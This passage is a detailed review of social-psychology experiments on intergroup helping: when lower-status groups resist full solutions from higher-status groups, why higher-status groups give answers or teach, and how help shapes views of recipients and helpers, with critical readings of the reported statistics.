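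A few of the published figures are also inconsistent. In the anagram experiment, the averages and standard deviations for mood imply an interaction with an F of about 2.2 (p about .14), but the reported F is 3.80. For the money that Arab pupils shared between schools after reading about the gap, the implied F for the interaction is about 2, but Nadler and Halabi report 7.27, which is close to what the same averages give for the overall effect of stability, whoever the helper was. The same calculation roughly reproduces most of their other results, so these two F values may be misprints or mislabelled tests. Nadler and Halabi also report a significant interaction when they scored the money choices a second way. Only the original data could show which figures are right.

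In the experiment on Arab identification, two average ratings of Jews are swapped between the text and the table. The reported tests match the values in the text, which support the model. If the table were correct, there would be no interaction.

These problems weaken individual results more than the overall pattern. The resentment appeared in both invented and real groups, and several of the simpler comparisons are strong. Arab pupils who got answers from a Jewish experimenter rated Jews 1.58 points lower when they believed the gap was narrowing, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance. There is good evidence that some members of lower-status groups dislike being given answers by a higher-status group when their own group is catching up. The evidence is much weaker on the size of the effect, and on whether it is caused by the stability of the status gap or by something that changes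 with it.

Nadler and Halabi defend stability as the explanation by noting that earlier researchers had varied it in similar ways, and that participants' answers showed they understood the information as intended. But participants who believed that the gap was less stable could also have thought more highly of their group. In the experiment with two schools, one of the two questions meant to check beliefs about stability asked about each school's chances of getting its graduates into prestigious university departments. That is at least partly a question about how the schools rank now.

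Their best reply is that the anagram experiment produced similar reactions even though students heard only that their classification might change, not that the gap was narrowing. But most of the relevant interactions in that experiment are borderline or absent. The classification also applied to the individual as well as the group, so a student who heard that it might change could have been hoping to leave the lower group rather than to raise its rank.

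Nadler and Halabi also considered whether people resent such help only because it is imposed on them. The experiment with two schools is partial evidence against this, since pupils there were free to ask for answers and still avoided them. Repeating it with several hundred pupils, and adding helpers from a school of equal rank, would test the most important result directly. Giving the pupils a reason to need the answers would show how reluctant they remain when avoiding answers puts them at a disadvantage.

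### Fairness and apologies

Later studies looked at what else might make help from a higher-status group acceptable. One possibility is the belief that society is fair. In the work by Chernyak-Hai and colleagues described above, participants who held this belief more strongly tended to prefer full solutions. The researchers controlled what participants learned about stability but could only measure this belief. People who hold it may differ in other ways, such as trusting Jewish helpers more, so the study doesn't show that the belief itself makes people accept full solutions.

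An apology can make help harder to accept. Halabi's *When intergroup apology is not enough* compared a formal apology on behalf of one group to another with a personal apology, both from an Israeli official. When the hierarchy seemed unstable, Arab students who had encountered the formal apology asked a Jewish study coordinator for less dependency-oriented help and more autonomy-oriented help. A formal apology presumably reminds people that they are dealing with another group, and perhaps makes them wonder what that group wants in return.

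These students switched to autonomy-oriented help more readily than the pupils in the two-school experiment, where fewer requests for answers mostly meant more refusals. The result also fits the model better than the finding by Chernyak-Hai and colleagues that people who doubted that society was fair were open to autonomy-oriented help when the hierarchy was stable. Neither study shows why the results differ, because the two varied different things alongside stability.

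In a second experiment, Halabi asked Ethiopian Jewish immigrants to Israel to read about an Ethiopian student who received a full solution from an Israeli Jewish student without asking for it. They reacted more negatively to this help after a formal apology than after a personal one, again when the hierarchy was unstable. Both students were Jewish, so the resentment isn't limited to the conflict between Arabs and Jews. However, the participants were judging help that someone else received, and people may be quicker to take offence on behalf of their group when they don't need the help themselves.

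### Refusing help to disprove a stereotype

People can also refuse help so as not to confirm what others think of their group. Wakefield, Hopkins and Greenwood (2012), in *Thanks, But No Thanks*, tested this with 86 women studying psychology at a Scottish university. While each woman sat at a computer, a research assistant behind her pretended to take a call from Joe, a plumber who was working in the assistant's flat and had moved some of her things without asking. The assistant then complained to half of the women that Joe was the most impatient person in the world, and to the other half that he was a typical man, who thought women couldn't do anything on their own.

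The women then had 90 seconds to solve ten anagrams, seven of them hard. For each one, they could ask an off-campus research team for a small hint, a large hint or the full answer, or ask for no help. The team was fictitious, and its three members had either all women's names or all men's names. Wakefield and colleagues scored a small hint as 1, a large hint as 2 and a full answer as 4, then expressed each woman's total as a percentage of the maximum possible for the anagrams she had not solved.

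Women who had heard the remark about typical men scored 48%, compared with 57% for the others (p = .013). Among the women who had heard it, those who asked for more help also felt worse afterwards, while the other women's mood was unrelated to how much help they asked for. Asking for help may have made the women feel worse, or women who already felt discouraged may have asked for more.

The effect is real but modest. A woman who asked for a large hint on every unsolved anagram would score 50%, so even women who had just heard the stereotype asked for a good deal of help. The score would fall whether some women went without help or asked for hints instead of answers, so it doesn't show which kind of help they gave up. A commentary in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, noted that the overheard remark was hardly subtle and that the experiment unfortunately had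 no group of women who heard no call, a comparison Wakefield and colleagues had themselves suggested adding.

The sex of the helpers made no difference, which the status-relations model doesn't easily explain. If the women mainly wanted to avoid depending on a higher-status group, they should have asked other women for more help than they asked men. Wakefield and colleagues had expected no difference, because they reasoned that a woman who wants to show that she doesn't fit the stereotype has to manage without help, whether men or women offer it.

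Unlike the Scottish students, Arab pupils in Israel accepted answers from an experimenter of their own group without any sign of resentment, possibly because nobody had just told them that outsiders considered Arabs helpless. The model treats dependence on the other group as the threat, but the Scottish students seem to have felt threatened by looking dependent on anyone.

In an experiment with 45 people, Wakefield, Hopkins and Greenwood (*Meta-stereotypes, social image and help seeking*) found that participants sought less help when they believed that outsiders saw their national group as dependent. *Help seeking helps* (2011), a University of Dundee thesis, reports that people adapt their help seeking to the stereotype they want to disprove, and that some stereotypes lead them to seek more help. For instance, a group with a reputation for arrogance might benefit from asking for help.

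Some members of lower-status groups don't object to the stereotype. *Need Some Help, Honey?*, by Bareket, Shnabel and colleagues, reports five studies, with 2,339 participants, of help between women and men with domestic tasks. Both sexes gave or sought dependency-oriented help, especially if they endorsed benevolent sexism, the belief that women are warm but not very capable and that men should look after them. Similarly, Arab participants who considered the hierarchy fair preferred full solutions from Jews. In both cases, people who accepted the hierarchy were more comfortable with dependence.

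Men who endorsed benevolent sexism were also more inclined to ask women for direct help with traditionally feminine tasks, such as cooking a dish, than for the means to do them on their own. These men belonged to the higher-status group, but relying on women for this help evidently did not threaten their standing. Cooking, like the car stuck in the mud in Nadler's example, presumably matters little to their identity as men. A man who never learns to cook can even present this as a sign that cooking is women's work. Whether people mind getting a full solution therefore depends partly on whether they think their group ought to have the skill.

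The Scottish and domestic studies extend the research beyond Israel, but they do not repeat the original experiments because they used different groups, tasks and measures of help. Nadler warned in 2002 that relations between Arabs and Jews in Israel are unusual and that results from them may not apply in other countries. Researchers still rely heavily on this setting. *Seeking or receiving help* (2026), which concerns recipients' sense of control and their opinions of the helper, again studied Arab high school pupils and adults in Israel.

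## Which kind of help do higher-status groups offer, and why?

When members of a higher-status group think a lower-status group is catching up, they tend to become less willing to give it the means to help itself. They sometimes also give it more full solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. When their lead looks stable, they often prefer to give hints or training, although the status-relations model predicts dependency-oriented help in secure hierarchies too.

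### Helping a rival school

Helping a rival usually improves its results, so people who want to stay ahead seem to have good reason not to help. *Defensive Helping* (Nadler, Harpaz-Gorodeisky and Ben-David, 2009) tested whether they help anyway, in three experiments with 255 Israeli pupils aged 16 to 18. The 2007 chapter by Nadler and colleagues gives procedures and averages for what appear to be the same experiments.

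The first experiment used groups created for the study, made up of people who supposedly tend to overestimate or underestimate. The researchers varied how strongly pupils identified with their own group and how much the other group threatened its status. Each pupil then gave a 12-problem test to a member of the other group and could help with eight of the problems. Pupils who identified strongly with their group and faced the greater threat gave the most help.

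The researchers used real schools to test whether the threat increased help simply by putting pupils in a bad mood, since people sometimes help others to cheer themselves up. Pupils learned that another school threatened their own school's academic standing. Some could then help a pupil from that school, and others a pupil from an uninvolved one. A control group faced no threat. Among pupils who identified strongly with their school, help averaged 5.8 for the threatening school, 2.9 for the uninvolved school and 3.5 in the control group. A bad mood should have increased help for the uninvolved school too.

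These pupils also gave the threatening school as much help with easy problems as with hard ones. Someone who mainly wants to meet a need should help more when the problem is hard, so Nadler and colleagues concluded that the pupils were defending their school's standing. The result is evidence that the pupils weren't mainly concerned about need, but it doesn't show what they wanted instead. A pupil who wanted to show how much people at her school know would also help with easy problems. So would a pupil who was generous without much thought, although such generosity wouldn't explain why the threatening school got twice as much help as the uninvolved one.

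Both experiments were about rivals rather than a higher- and a lower-status group, and their results concern how much help pupils gave, not which kind. The last experiment covered both status and the kind of help. Pupils heard that their school ranked above another in the Negev, a region of southern Israel, and that the difference had either stayed the same or shrunk in recent years. They read an article that praised their own school, one that praised the region's schools in general, or a neutral one. They could then give a pupil from the lower-ranked school full solutions, hints or no help.

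| Article | Full solutions, constant gap | Full solutions, narrowing gap |
|---|---|---|
| Praised their own school | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Praised the region's schools | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Neutral | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Only pupils who had read about their own school gave significantly more full solutions when the gap was narrowing. They also gave fewer hints, an average of 1.8 compared with 3.2 when the gap was constant. Their total number of hints and solutions was about the same in both cases (5.3 with a narrowing gap and 5.0 with a constant one), so news that the other school was catching up mainly changed the kind of help they gave.

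This matches Nadler and Halabi's result for pupils at a lower-ranked school. In both cases, a change in the hierarchy seems to have affected only pupils who had just thought about their school with pride.

*Defensive Helping* reports that the article about the region reversed the pattern, leading pupils to choose hints over defensive help. Nadler and colleagues suggest that seeing both schools as part of one larger group makes the other school's progress less threatening. But when the gap was narrowing, pupils who had read about the region gave about as many full solutions as those who had read the neutral article (1.0 and 1.2), and only the article praising their own school led to a clearly different number. Organisers of a tutoring scheme between two schools might therefore achieve as much by leaving out appeals to school pride as by stressing what the schools have in common.

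### Holding back the means of self-help

Research with adults suggests that threat mostly makes people less willing to give autonomy-oriented help. Jackson and Esses (2000) led some participants to see immigrants as economic competitors. These participants became less supportive of help that would empower immigrants, but their support for other kinds of help did not fall, and there is no sign that it rose. The overall balance of the help they supported therefore shifted towards dependency-oriented help.

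In *On helping lower status out-groups*, Cunningham and Platow (2007) asked members of a relatively high-status group to respond to imagined situations. When the group's high status was unstable, participants supported empowering help less for a lower-status outgroup than for their own group. When it was stable, their support for giving the outgroup such help was not significantly lower than for their own group.

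Some people also care more than others about keeping groups ranked, a preference psychologists call social dominance orientation. In *When and How Do High Status Group Members Offer Help*, Halabi, Dovidio and Nadler (2008) asked 99 Jewish participants how likely they were to help Arab and Jewish students in various situations. Participants with a stronger preference for hierarchy offered less help to Arab students, especially when they felt their group's status was under threat, but no less to Jewish students. When they said they would help, they were more likely to offer dependency-oriented help to Arab students than to Jewish ones.

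The results support the status-relations model on the kind of help but not on the amount, because these participants gave less help when threatened rather than more. People who want to preserve a hierarchy can evidently do so by refusing to help at all. Jackson and Esses likewise found that people with a stronger preference for hierarchy were less willing to empower immigrants.

In *Give Them Fish or Teach Them to Fish?*, Ferolino (2018) examined this question in public policy in the Philippines. He gave 72 well-off university students a made-up newspaper editorial saying that the gap between rich and poor was either narrowing fast or not changing. The students then rated their support for small tax increases to pay for anti-poverty programmes. Some programmes were dependency-oriented, such as five-month jobs and loans for the first year of college, and others were autonomy-oriented, such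 as business training and college scholarships.

In a second study, 76 adults who considered themselves above the middle of the social scale read the same editorials and rated one of two real types of programme, conditional or unconditional cash transfers. Conditional transfers pay poor families only if they meet requirements such as sending their children to school and taking them for medical check-ups, while unconditional transfers have no such requirements. In a pretest, 60 other people had judged that conditional transfers promote dependency and unconditional ones promote self-sufficiency.

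| Average support | Gap narrowing | Gap constant |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency-oriented programmes | 5.46 | 3.98 |
| Autonomy-oriented programmes | 3.84 | 5.38 |
| Conditional cash transfers | 5.40 | 3.42 |
| Unconditional cash transfers | 3.17 | 5.09 |

Both studies fit the idea that well-off people prefer to keep the poor dependent when the poor are catching up, but the effects are suspiciously large. Among people who read about a narrowing gap, support for the two types of cash transfer differed by about three standard deviations, and even one would be very large. Ferolino also writes that participants in the first study rated their support from 1 to 5, which can't be right if two of the averages are above 5.

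The programmes differed in generosity as well as in how much independence they offered. A scholarship is more generous than a loan, and the autonomy-oriented programmes also offered insurance for treatment in any hospital, while the dependency-oriented ones offered help with public hospital bills. Students who felt threatened may therefore have wanted to give the poor less, regardless of how it affected poor people's independence. In the second study, people who felt threatened may have liked conditional transfers because the conditions gave them some control over how poor families behaved. Ferolino warns that his results don't show that conditional transfers create dependency, and cites research in which such transfers encouraged recipients to work more.

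These studies also complicate the model's account of secure hierarchies. Ferolino's participants preferred autonomy-oriented programmes when the gap was constant, and the Israeli pupils who had read about their own school gave more hints than answers. Perhaps people are more willing to teach when they aren't worried about their lead. However, the researchers varied only whether the hierarchy seemed stable, and people might be less willing to teach if they also considered the hierarchy fair.

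### Threat when other people expect help

Knab and colleagues have produced the largest body of evidence on whether threatened people give more dependency-oriented help. They reasoned that such help lets threatened people do what friends and family expect while keeping recipients dependent.

Knab and colleagues tested this in four surveys about refugees and one about Arab citizens of Israel. Participants rated how far the group threatened their country's economy, public safety and way of life. They also estimated how many people around them held certain views, such as that supporting refugees is important. To measure dependency-oriented help, the researchers asked, for example, whether participants would sign a petition for refugees to receive food coupons and clothes. For autonomy-oriented help, they asked about a petition for financial support so that refugees could provide for themselves.

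The table shows how threat was related to each kind of help. A negative correlation means that people who felt more threatened were less willing to help. The last two columns show how much willingness to give dependency-oriented help changed with each extra point of threat, separately for people who saw weak and strong norms of helping.

| Survey | Correlation with dependency-oriented help | Correlation with autonomy-oriented help | Change under weak norms | Change under strong norms |
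|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a: Germany, refugees (350 people) | −.21 | −.64 | −0.33 | +0.17 (not significant) |
| Study 1b: Israel, refugees (363) | −.43 | −.63 | −0.34 | −0.18 |
| Study 2a: German town, refugees (110) | −.09 (not significant) | −.51 | −0.31 | +0.29 (not significant) |
| Study 2b: Germany, Ukrainian refugees (130) | +.12 (not significant) | −.63 | No significant interaction | No significant interaction |
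| Study 3: Israel, Arab citizens (365) | −.63 | −.65 | −0.55 | −0.41 |

In Study 1a, people who felt more threatened were less willing to give either kind of help, although the drop was much smaller for dependency-oriented help. As Knab and colleagues had predicted, the effect of threat depended on how strong the norms were. Under weak norms, threatened people were clearly less willing to give dependency-oriented help. Under strong norms they were slightly more willing, but this increase was not statistically significant (p = .088), and Knab and colleagues call it weak support for their hypothesis.

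In both Israeli surveys, people who felt threatened were less willing to give dependency-oriented help. Strong norms reduced this drop but did not eliminate it. Because Israelis reported more threat than Germans did, Knab and colleagues suggest that norms may have less influence when people feel very threatened.

When Knab and colleagues pooled the data from all 1,322 participants, people under strong norms were significantly more willing to give dependency-oriented help the more threatened they felt (a rise of 0.18 for each point of threat). The claim that threat increases such help when others expect it is based on this result. But no single survey found a significant rise, and the Israeli surveys, which included more than half of the participants, found significant drops. Averaging the separate results would not produce a rise of that size, so differences between the samples probably contributed.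 Israelis reported more threat and, according to Knab and colleagues, generally more dependency-oriented help, so pooling them with Germans could make threat and help appear to rise together even if they didn't within either country.

Study 2a followed residents of a German town who lived near a new shelter for people arriving from Ukraine. Knab and colleagues measured threat and norms first, and willingness to help a week later. The interaction between threat and norms predicted dependency-oriented help at that point and again eight weeks later. Dependency-oriented help did not significantly predict the later interaction, which Knab and colleagues take as a sign that threat and norms affect helping rather than the other way around. But the estimates for the two directions were similar (0.22 and 0.25), and the second was just less precise. With only 110 residents, the survey provides little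 evidence about which came first.

An additional experiment, which Knab and colleagues mention briefly, provides better evidence about causes. Participants made to feel threatened were more willing than a control group to give dependency-oriented help if they perceived strong norms to help refugees.

The questions also make the surveys harder to interpret. German politicians have debated giving refugees coupons instead of money, so some people may sign a petition for food coupons because they want to limit what refugees can buy. That motive would fit the model, but it isn't quite the same as wanting to help. In Israel, people who were willing to give one kind of help were usually willing to give the other (correlations of .75 and .80), which suggests that they didn't distinguish much between them. All five surveys also measured what people said they would do rather than what they did.

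A person can also feel threatened by refugees without fearing that refugees will catch up. Someone who worries about crime or national culture may see no risk to their own group's rank. The pupils in *Defensive Helping* were worried specifically about another school threatening their own school's standing. They also had a role in which helping was an obvious thing to do and required little of them. These differences may explain why threat clearly increased dependency-oriented help in the school experiments but not in the surveys. On the present evidence, threat alone makes people much less willing to give autonomy-oriented help, but does not make them offer more dependency-oriented help. Strong norms may keep dependency-oriented help from falling as far, or raise it slightly.

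### Managers who solve problems and managers who teach

Managers often have to choose between solving an employee's problem and teaching the employee to solve it, which may eventually make the employee a rival. Paek and Kakkar (2025), in *To Give a Fish or to Teach How to Fish*, examined this choice in two experiments, a field study of 128 employees, and a field study of 105 supervisors and 420 employees.

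Paek and Kakkar distinguished two ways of holding a high rank. Dominant leaders assert authority and control, while prestige-oriented leaders want to earn respect and admiration. Paek and Kakkar proposed that dominant leaders would give more dependency-oriented help and less autonomy-oriented help, and that prestige-oriented leaders would do the opposite. *What Your Boss's Helping Style Means for Your Growth* (2025), a summary from Kakkar's business school, ISB, reports that dominant leaders keep employees reliant on them, whereas prestige-oriented leaders help employees become self-reliant. It adds that a zero-sum mindset, in which one person can win only if another loses, pushes leaders towards dependency-oriented help.

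According to ISB, dominant leaders rely even more on dependency-oriented help when their own status is threatened. This resembles defensive helping, except that the threat is to a manager's personal rank rather than a group's. But the supplement to *To Give a Fish or to Teach How to Fish* says that the larger field study's analysis of how status threat affected the two kinds of help was exploratory, so the result needs a further test planned in advance.

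To develop a questionnaire, Paek and Kakkar asked 50 American managers for examples of each kind of help. Examples of dependency-oriented help included answering a client on an employee's behalf and writing an Excel macro without explaining it. An example of autonomy-oriented help was letting the other person control the mouse while explaining where to click.

In a later sample of 100 working people, scores on dependency-oriented and autonomy-oriented help were almost unrelated (a correlation of −.06). A pupil in an experiment has to choose between an answer and a hint for each problem, but a manager can give plenty of both kinds of help in a week. A manager who habitually solves problems for others may therefore also teach often.

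The questionnaire results also suggest that some managers who take over a problem may want to keep control, while others may just be trying to be useful. Among 200 workers, people who gave more dependency-oriented help reported slightly more rudeness and similar behaviour towards colleagues (.19), but they were also slightly more likely to say that they did everything they could to serve their employees (.17).

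### Do helpers think the recipient can't cope?

People might also give full solutions because they doubt that the recipient could use a hint. They can have this doubt without being concerned about rank, and even young children seem to act on it. In *Children perpetuate competence-based inequality when they help peers*, Sierksma (2023) first found that children aged six to nine understand that a peer can learn more from hints than from answers. Children aged seven to nine then overheard that one unfamiliar peer was good at a task, either puzzles or maths, and that another was not, before they had the chance to help both. Nothing in the set-up suggested that the less able peer was about to overtake them. Sierksma concluded that children give less able peers less opportunity to practise and improve.

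Stereotypes can create the same doubts about a whole group. In the two studies in *Gendered Help*, participants considered male and female students who needed help with stereotypically masculine or feminine tasks. Participants were likely to offer dependency-oriented help to women who failed at a "masculine" task, and judged these women's abilities unfavourably. Stanford GSB (2014), commenting on related research by Nadler and Lily Chernyak-Hai, concluded that people tend to give less useful help to those who need it more.

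Low expectations could explain much of the dependency-oriented help that higher-status groups give, because low-ranking groups often have a reputation for low ability. But they don't explain why helpers would give more full answers when the gap is narrowing, since pupils who are catching up should be better able to use a hint. In *Defensive Helping*, pupils who had read about their own school gave more answers and fewer hints when the gap was narrowing, which fits status defence better. Those who had read the neutral article gave slightly fewer answers when the gap was narrowing, as we would expect if they were judging ability, but the difference was not significant.

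Nadler and colleagues accept that higher-status groups may also offer dependency-oriented help out of empathy. A person who feels sorry for someone may want to end the problem quickly, and solving it for them does that better than teaching them to solve it. Researchers could distinguish empathy from status defence by checking whether the helper switches to teaching once the urgent need has passed.

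### Helping to make a good impression

Groups also help in order to improve their reputation. *Demonstrating knowledge* (Van Leeuwen and Täuber, 2010) describes an earlier experiment in which Scottish participants considered the English stereotype that Scots are stingy. They became more generous towards the Welsh but not towards other Scots, presumably because generosity to an outgroup was better evidence against the stereotype.

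Van Leeuwen and Täuber asked whether lower-status groups help higher-status groups for a similar reason. They told 103 students at VU University Amsterdam that they belonged to a team competing in a general knowledge quiz against a team from the University of Amsterdam. Some learned that their team had lost the first round by 31 correct answers to 22, and others that it had won by the same score. In the next round, the students had 16 chances to send an answer to the other team. Some received requests for answers, while others could only offer them.

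Students sent more answers when the other team asked (11.8 compared with 8.3). Those who thought the other team needed their answers also sent more, so concern about need was part of the reason they helped. But on the losing team, students who knew more sent more answers only when the other team had asked. Van Leeuwen and Täuber suggest that members of lower-status groups may hesitate to offer a higher-status group help because it can look presumptuous, and that a request removes this worry.

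Among the winning students, knowledge affected only unrequested offers of help. Van Leeuwen and Täuber hadn't expected this. They speculate that members of a higher-status group feel obliged to answer requests, but may volunteer an answer only if they are sure of it, because a wrong one would embarrass their group. If so, a higher-status group's concern for its reputation can make it offer less help as well as more.

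A second experiment, with 75 students, tested whether members of the losing team wanted to show what they knew. When asked for help, some students could send only their own answers, while others could send correct answers from the experimenter. The other team knew where the answers came from. Among losing students, those who knew more sent more answers, but only when the answers were their own. Losing students also reported a stronger wish to make their team look good, and a stronger attachment to it, than winning students did. This suggests that they wanted to raise the team's standing rather than to look cleverer than their teammates.

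The students in these experiments sent complete answers rather than hints. A lower-status group can therefore use full solutions to challenge its rank, just as a higher-status group can use them to defend its own. A desire to display knowledge could also explain some defensive helping. Wu and colleagues argue that dependency-oriented help lets employees who feel threatened look competent and helpful without giving away the knowledge that sets them apart. A hint also shows knowledge, but it passes some of that knowledge on. Shi, Dai and colleagues (2024) examined in three experiments whether recipients recognise such motives.

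Lower-status groups also help higher-status groups when doing so can improve their image in other ways. In *When Do Low Status Groups Help High Status Groups?*, Owuamalam and Rubin let students at Keele University offer to help raise money for students at the higher-status University of Birmingham. Students were most willing to help if they identified strongly with Keele, had been thinking about a negative view that others held of their group, and believed that someone from Birmingham would see their response. In a second study, psychology students who had considered such a view were more willing to help junior doctors only if they thought helping would benefit their group's reputation.

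A group may sometimes help a rival because it needs that rival to keep existing. Berendt, van Leeuwen and Uhrich argue in *Can't Live With Them, Can't Live Without Them* that people can lose part of their group's identity if the outgroup they usually compare it with disappears. A football supporter might therefore give money to save a rival club from bankruptcy while still hoping to beat it every season.

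## Does the kind of help change how recipients are seen and how they fare?

People who receive answers can look less able than people who receive hints, although the most direct evidence comes from children. The evidence that dependency-oriented help keeps a lower-status group behind is much weaker. Most of the experiments ended within an hour or so, and the field studies compared forms of aid, such as cash and vouchers, that only loosely match the two kinds of help.

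According to the status-relations model, full solutions both mark recipients as inferior and help keep them in a lower position. Either effect can occur without the other. If a tutor from the wealthy school whispers "sixty" to the pupil, her classmates have no reason to think less of her, but she still can't work out the speed of the bus. If the tutor announces the answer to the whole class and the pupil learns the method at home that evening, her classmates may still think she is bad at maths long after she has caught up.

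### Asking for help while rich or poor

Nadler's 2002 paper describes two experiments on how observers judge someone who asks for help. In each, 60 first-year psychology students at Tel Aviv University watched a videotape of a 12-year-old girl talking to a school counsellor after failing an important course. In one version she mentioned that her father was a lawyer and that they lived in one of the area's most prestigious neighbourhoods. In the other, her father was a school janitor and they lived in one of the poorest. Some students learned that she had asked for help, some that she had been referred, and some heard nothing about help.

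Students in the first experiment predicted how well the girl would do. Those in the second rated how much her failure was due to a lack of ability, so higher numbers in the last two rows of the table mean a worse judgement.

| Average rating | Asked for help | Referred | No information about help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the course, rich girl | 4.6 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Success in the course, poor girl | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
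| Future school achievement, rich girl | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Future school achievement, poor girl | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Failed for lack of ability, rich girl | 3.8 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Failed for lack of ability, poor girl | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.6 |

Students expected significantly more of the rich girl than of the poor one when the girl had asked for help, but about the same of both when she hadn't. Asking seems to have lowered expectations of the poor girl, but Nadler tested the difference between the two girls, not the difference that asking made to each. Judging by calculations from the published figures, the drop in the poor girl's expected school achievement was probably significant, but the drop in her expected success in the course could easily be due to chance.

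In the second experiment, students were less inclined to blame the rich girl's failure on a lack of ability if she had asked for help, perhaps because they took the request as a sign of determination. For the poor girl, asking made no difference to how able she seemed. Asking for help therefore reflected better on the rich girl than on the poor girl in both experiments, but it clearly counted against the poor girl in at most one. Each condition had just ten students, and the videotapes did not vary the kind of help.

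In *Helping Them Stay Where They Are*, Nadler and Chernyak-Hai (2014) examined the kind of help people give. According to Stanford GSB, they first had Israeli adults work online with a partner who had supposedly done well or badly on an earlier task. Participants tended to give guidance to strong partners and solutions to weak ones. Asking for help raised their opinion of strong partners and lowered their opinion of weak ones. Two further experiments produced similar results for wealth and social position. Participants took the same request as evidence of motivation when it came from a high-status person and of weakness when it came from a low-status person.

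In a fourth experiment, observers watched a video in which a rich or poor student asked either to be taught the mathematical principles behind a problem or for someone to solve many similar problems and show her the answers. When the student asked to be taught, observers thought the poor student was more capable and more motivated to succeed than the rich one. They may have expected a poor student to want answers and been impressed when she didn't. Low status doesn't always make a request look bad, and a person can apparently make a better impression by asking for the means to solve the problem.

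### Do answers look worse than hints?

These experiments mostly concern what people ask for, but Sierksma tested whether the kind of help people receive affects how others see them. Children aged six to nine watched animated videos in which one group of children got hints and another got the correct answers. Of these viewers, 134 said which group was smarter and 119 said which would learn more. They chose the group that got hints more often than chance, by 0.45 standard deviations for being smarter and 0.90 for learning more. The youngest children thought the two groups were equally smart but still expected the group that got hints to learn more.

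Because the children had to pick one group, a slight preference would have been enough to produce this result. But the videos gave them no other reason to prefer either group, so the kind of help must have influenced their choice.

Help can also affect how people who never received it are seen. Sierksma and Shutts (2025), in *The Unintended Negative Consequences of Help in Childhood*, describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which children aged four to six saw an adult help one group and not another. The children thought the helped group was less smart, including new members they had not seen receive help, which is much like applying a stereotype. The experiment is probably the closest evidence that help can make a whole group seem less capable, although it compared help with no help rather than answers with hints.

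It is harder to say how much receiving help contributes to real stereotypes. Children from poor families may get more help at school, but classmates can also notice their clothes, accents or marks. Sierksma and Shutts call for studies that separate the effect of receiving help from the effects of such differences.

Guessing that someone who is given answers is less able can also be reasonable, because teachers do give extra help to pupils who are struggling. The guess becomes unfair when helpers give answers because of a stereotype, as they might for the women who failed at a "masculine" task in *Gendered Help*. An onlooker could then mistake the helpers' prejudice for evidence about the women's ability.

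Sierksma and Shutts suggest that schools could tailor help to each child, for example through learning apps, so that classmates don't see who gets it. Privacy would stop classmates from drawing conclusions about the children who get help, but it wouldn't help a child whose app gave her answers she couldn't have worked out herself.

### How recipients see themselves

Recipients may also conclude that they are less able, and hints seem to be almost as harmful as answers in this respect. Sierksma and Brummelman (2025), in *Here, Let Me Do It for You*, ran three experiments with 619 Dutch children aged seven to nine. In the first, each child did six puzzles and was told that three of the answers were right, whatever the real score. The child then learned from the computer that a researcher had decided they needed the correct answer, a hint or no help with the seventh puzzle.

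Across the three experiments, children who got the answer rated their puzzle ability 0.32 points lower on a six-point scale than children who got no help, and children who got a hint rated theirs 0.29 points lower. In the third experiment, both kinds of help made children less willing to choose difficult puzzles later. The drop in self-rated ability was significant in only some of the experiments, and the second, conducted online during the COVID-19 pandemic, showed few effects of any kind.

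The children did dislike getting the answer more than getting a hint. Later, 26% of those who got the answer misreported what had happened, compared with 12% of those who got a hint. Of the 53 children who got the answer and misreported it, 32 said they had received no help and 21 said a hint. Sierksma and Brummelman suggest that these children may have been ashamed, but did not measure shame.

These results fit poorly with the idea that giving a hint expresses confidence in the recipient. However, the children had just heard that an adult thought they needed help. Hearing this could have lowered their opinion of themselves whichever kind of help followed, especially since some other children supposedly needed none. The children also had not asked for help, and a hint may be more encouraging to a child who wants one.

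Adults can also feel that help lowers their standing. In the Chinese workplace survey by Wu and colleagues, employees who received one point more help on a seven-point scale reported, on average, 0.16 points more status threat. Help explained only about 3% of the variation in how threatened employees felt. The link was stronger among those who saw their workplace as highly competitive (0.24) and not statistically significant among those who saw little competition (0.07).

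The signs of reciprocity were much stronger. Apart from any effect of threat, each extra point of help received went with 0.42 points more autonomy-oriented help given to colleagues a week later. The indirect effect through threat reduced this by only 0.03 points. If the larger figure reflects gratitude, gratitude mattered far more than threatened status to whether these employees taught others. But Wu and colleagues didn't measure gratitude, and people in friendly teams may both receive and give more help of every kind. The researchers also measured how much help employees had received but not whether it came as solutions or training, so the study can't show whether full solutions are more threatening.

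### Recipients judge the helper too

Full solutions can also damage the helper's reputation. Shi and colleagues studied this with 677 participants in China, who read about technological aid to their country from an unnamed "Country X". In the first experiment, 120 people read that Country X had supported 162 projects. Half were told that most of the projects involved technology licences and staff training, and the rest that most involved finished products and critical components such as chips.

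On a seven-point scale, participants rated the country that shared its technology much warmer than the one that mainly supplied products (5.30 versus 3.58, a difference of 1.18 standard deviations) and more competent (5.91 versus 5.22, or 0.64 standard deviations). Much of the effect on warmth seemed to come from beliefs about motives, since participants thought the country that supplied products was less altruistic and more concerned with protecting its own position.

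In a second experiment, Country X also asked China for help. Participants thought Country X was least warm when it supplied finished products but wanted China to share its knowledge in return. The third experiment compared aid for making computer chips with aid for producing olive oil. The kind of help affected how warm the helper seemed only when the aid was for chips, and in that case it also affected how willing participants were to accept the aid. People may not mind depending on another country for olive oil.

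The effects also shrank in the third experiment, in which Shi and colleagues didn't ask about motives, so the earlier questions probably prompted some of the suspicion. In the second experiment, they excluded 182 of the 495 people recruited, mostly for misunderstanding the kind of aid described. People who pay less attention to how aid works would presumably react less strongly.

These participants judged the helper rather than the recipient. The results support the model's account of why people resent dependency-oriented help, but they don't show that anyone thinks less of a country for receiving it. A group that gives full solutions to look superior may be making a mistake, since recipients in this case thought the helper less competent as well as colder.

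### Cash, vouchers and training in Panama

Help can entrench a low position if recipients stop trying once someone takes over. Sierksma and Shutts describe a 2021 experiment by Leonard and colleagues in which an experimenter either did puzzles for children aged four and five or taught them how to do them. The children then tried to open a box, not knowing that it could not be opened. Children whose puzzles had been done for them gave up sooner than those who had been taught. Sierksma and Brummelman, however, found no significant effect of help on how long the older children in their study persisted at a task. Neither result shows whether children are still less persistent a month later.

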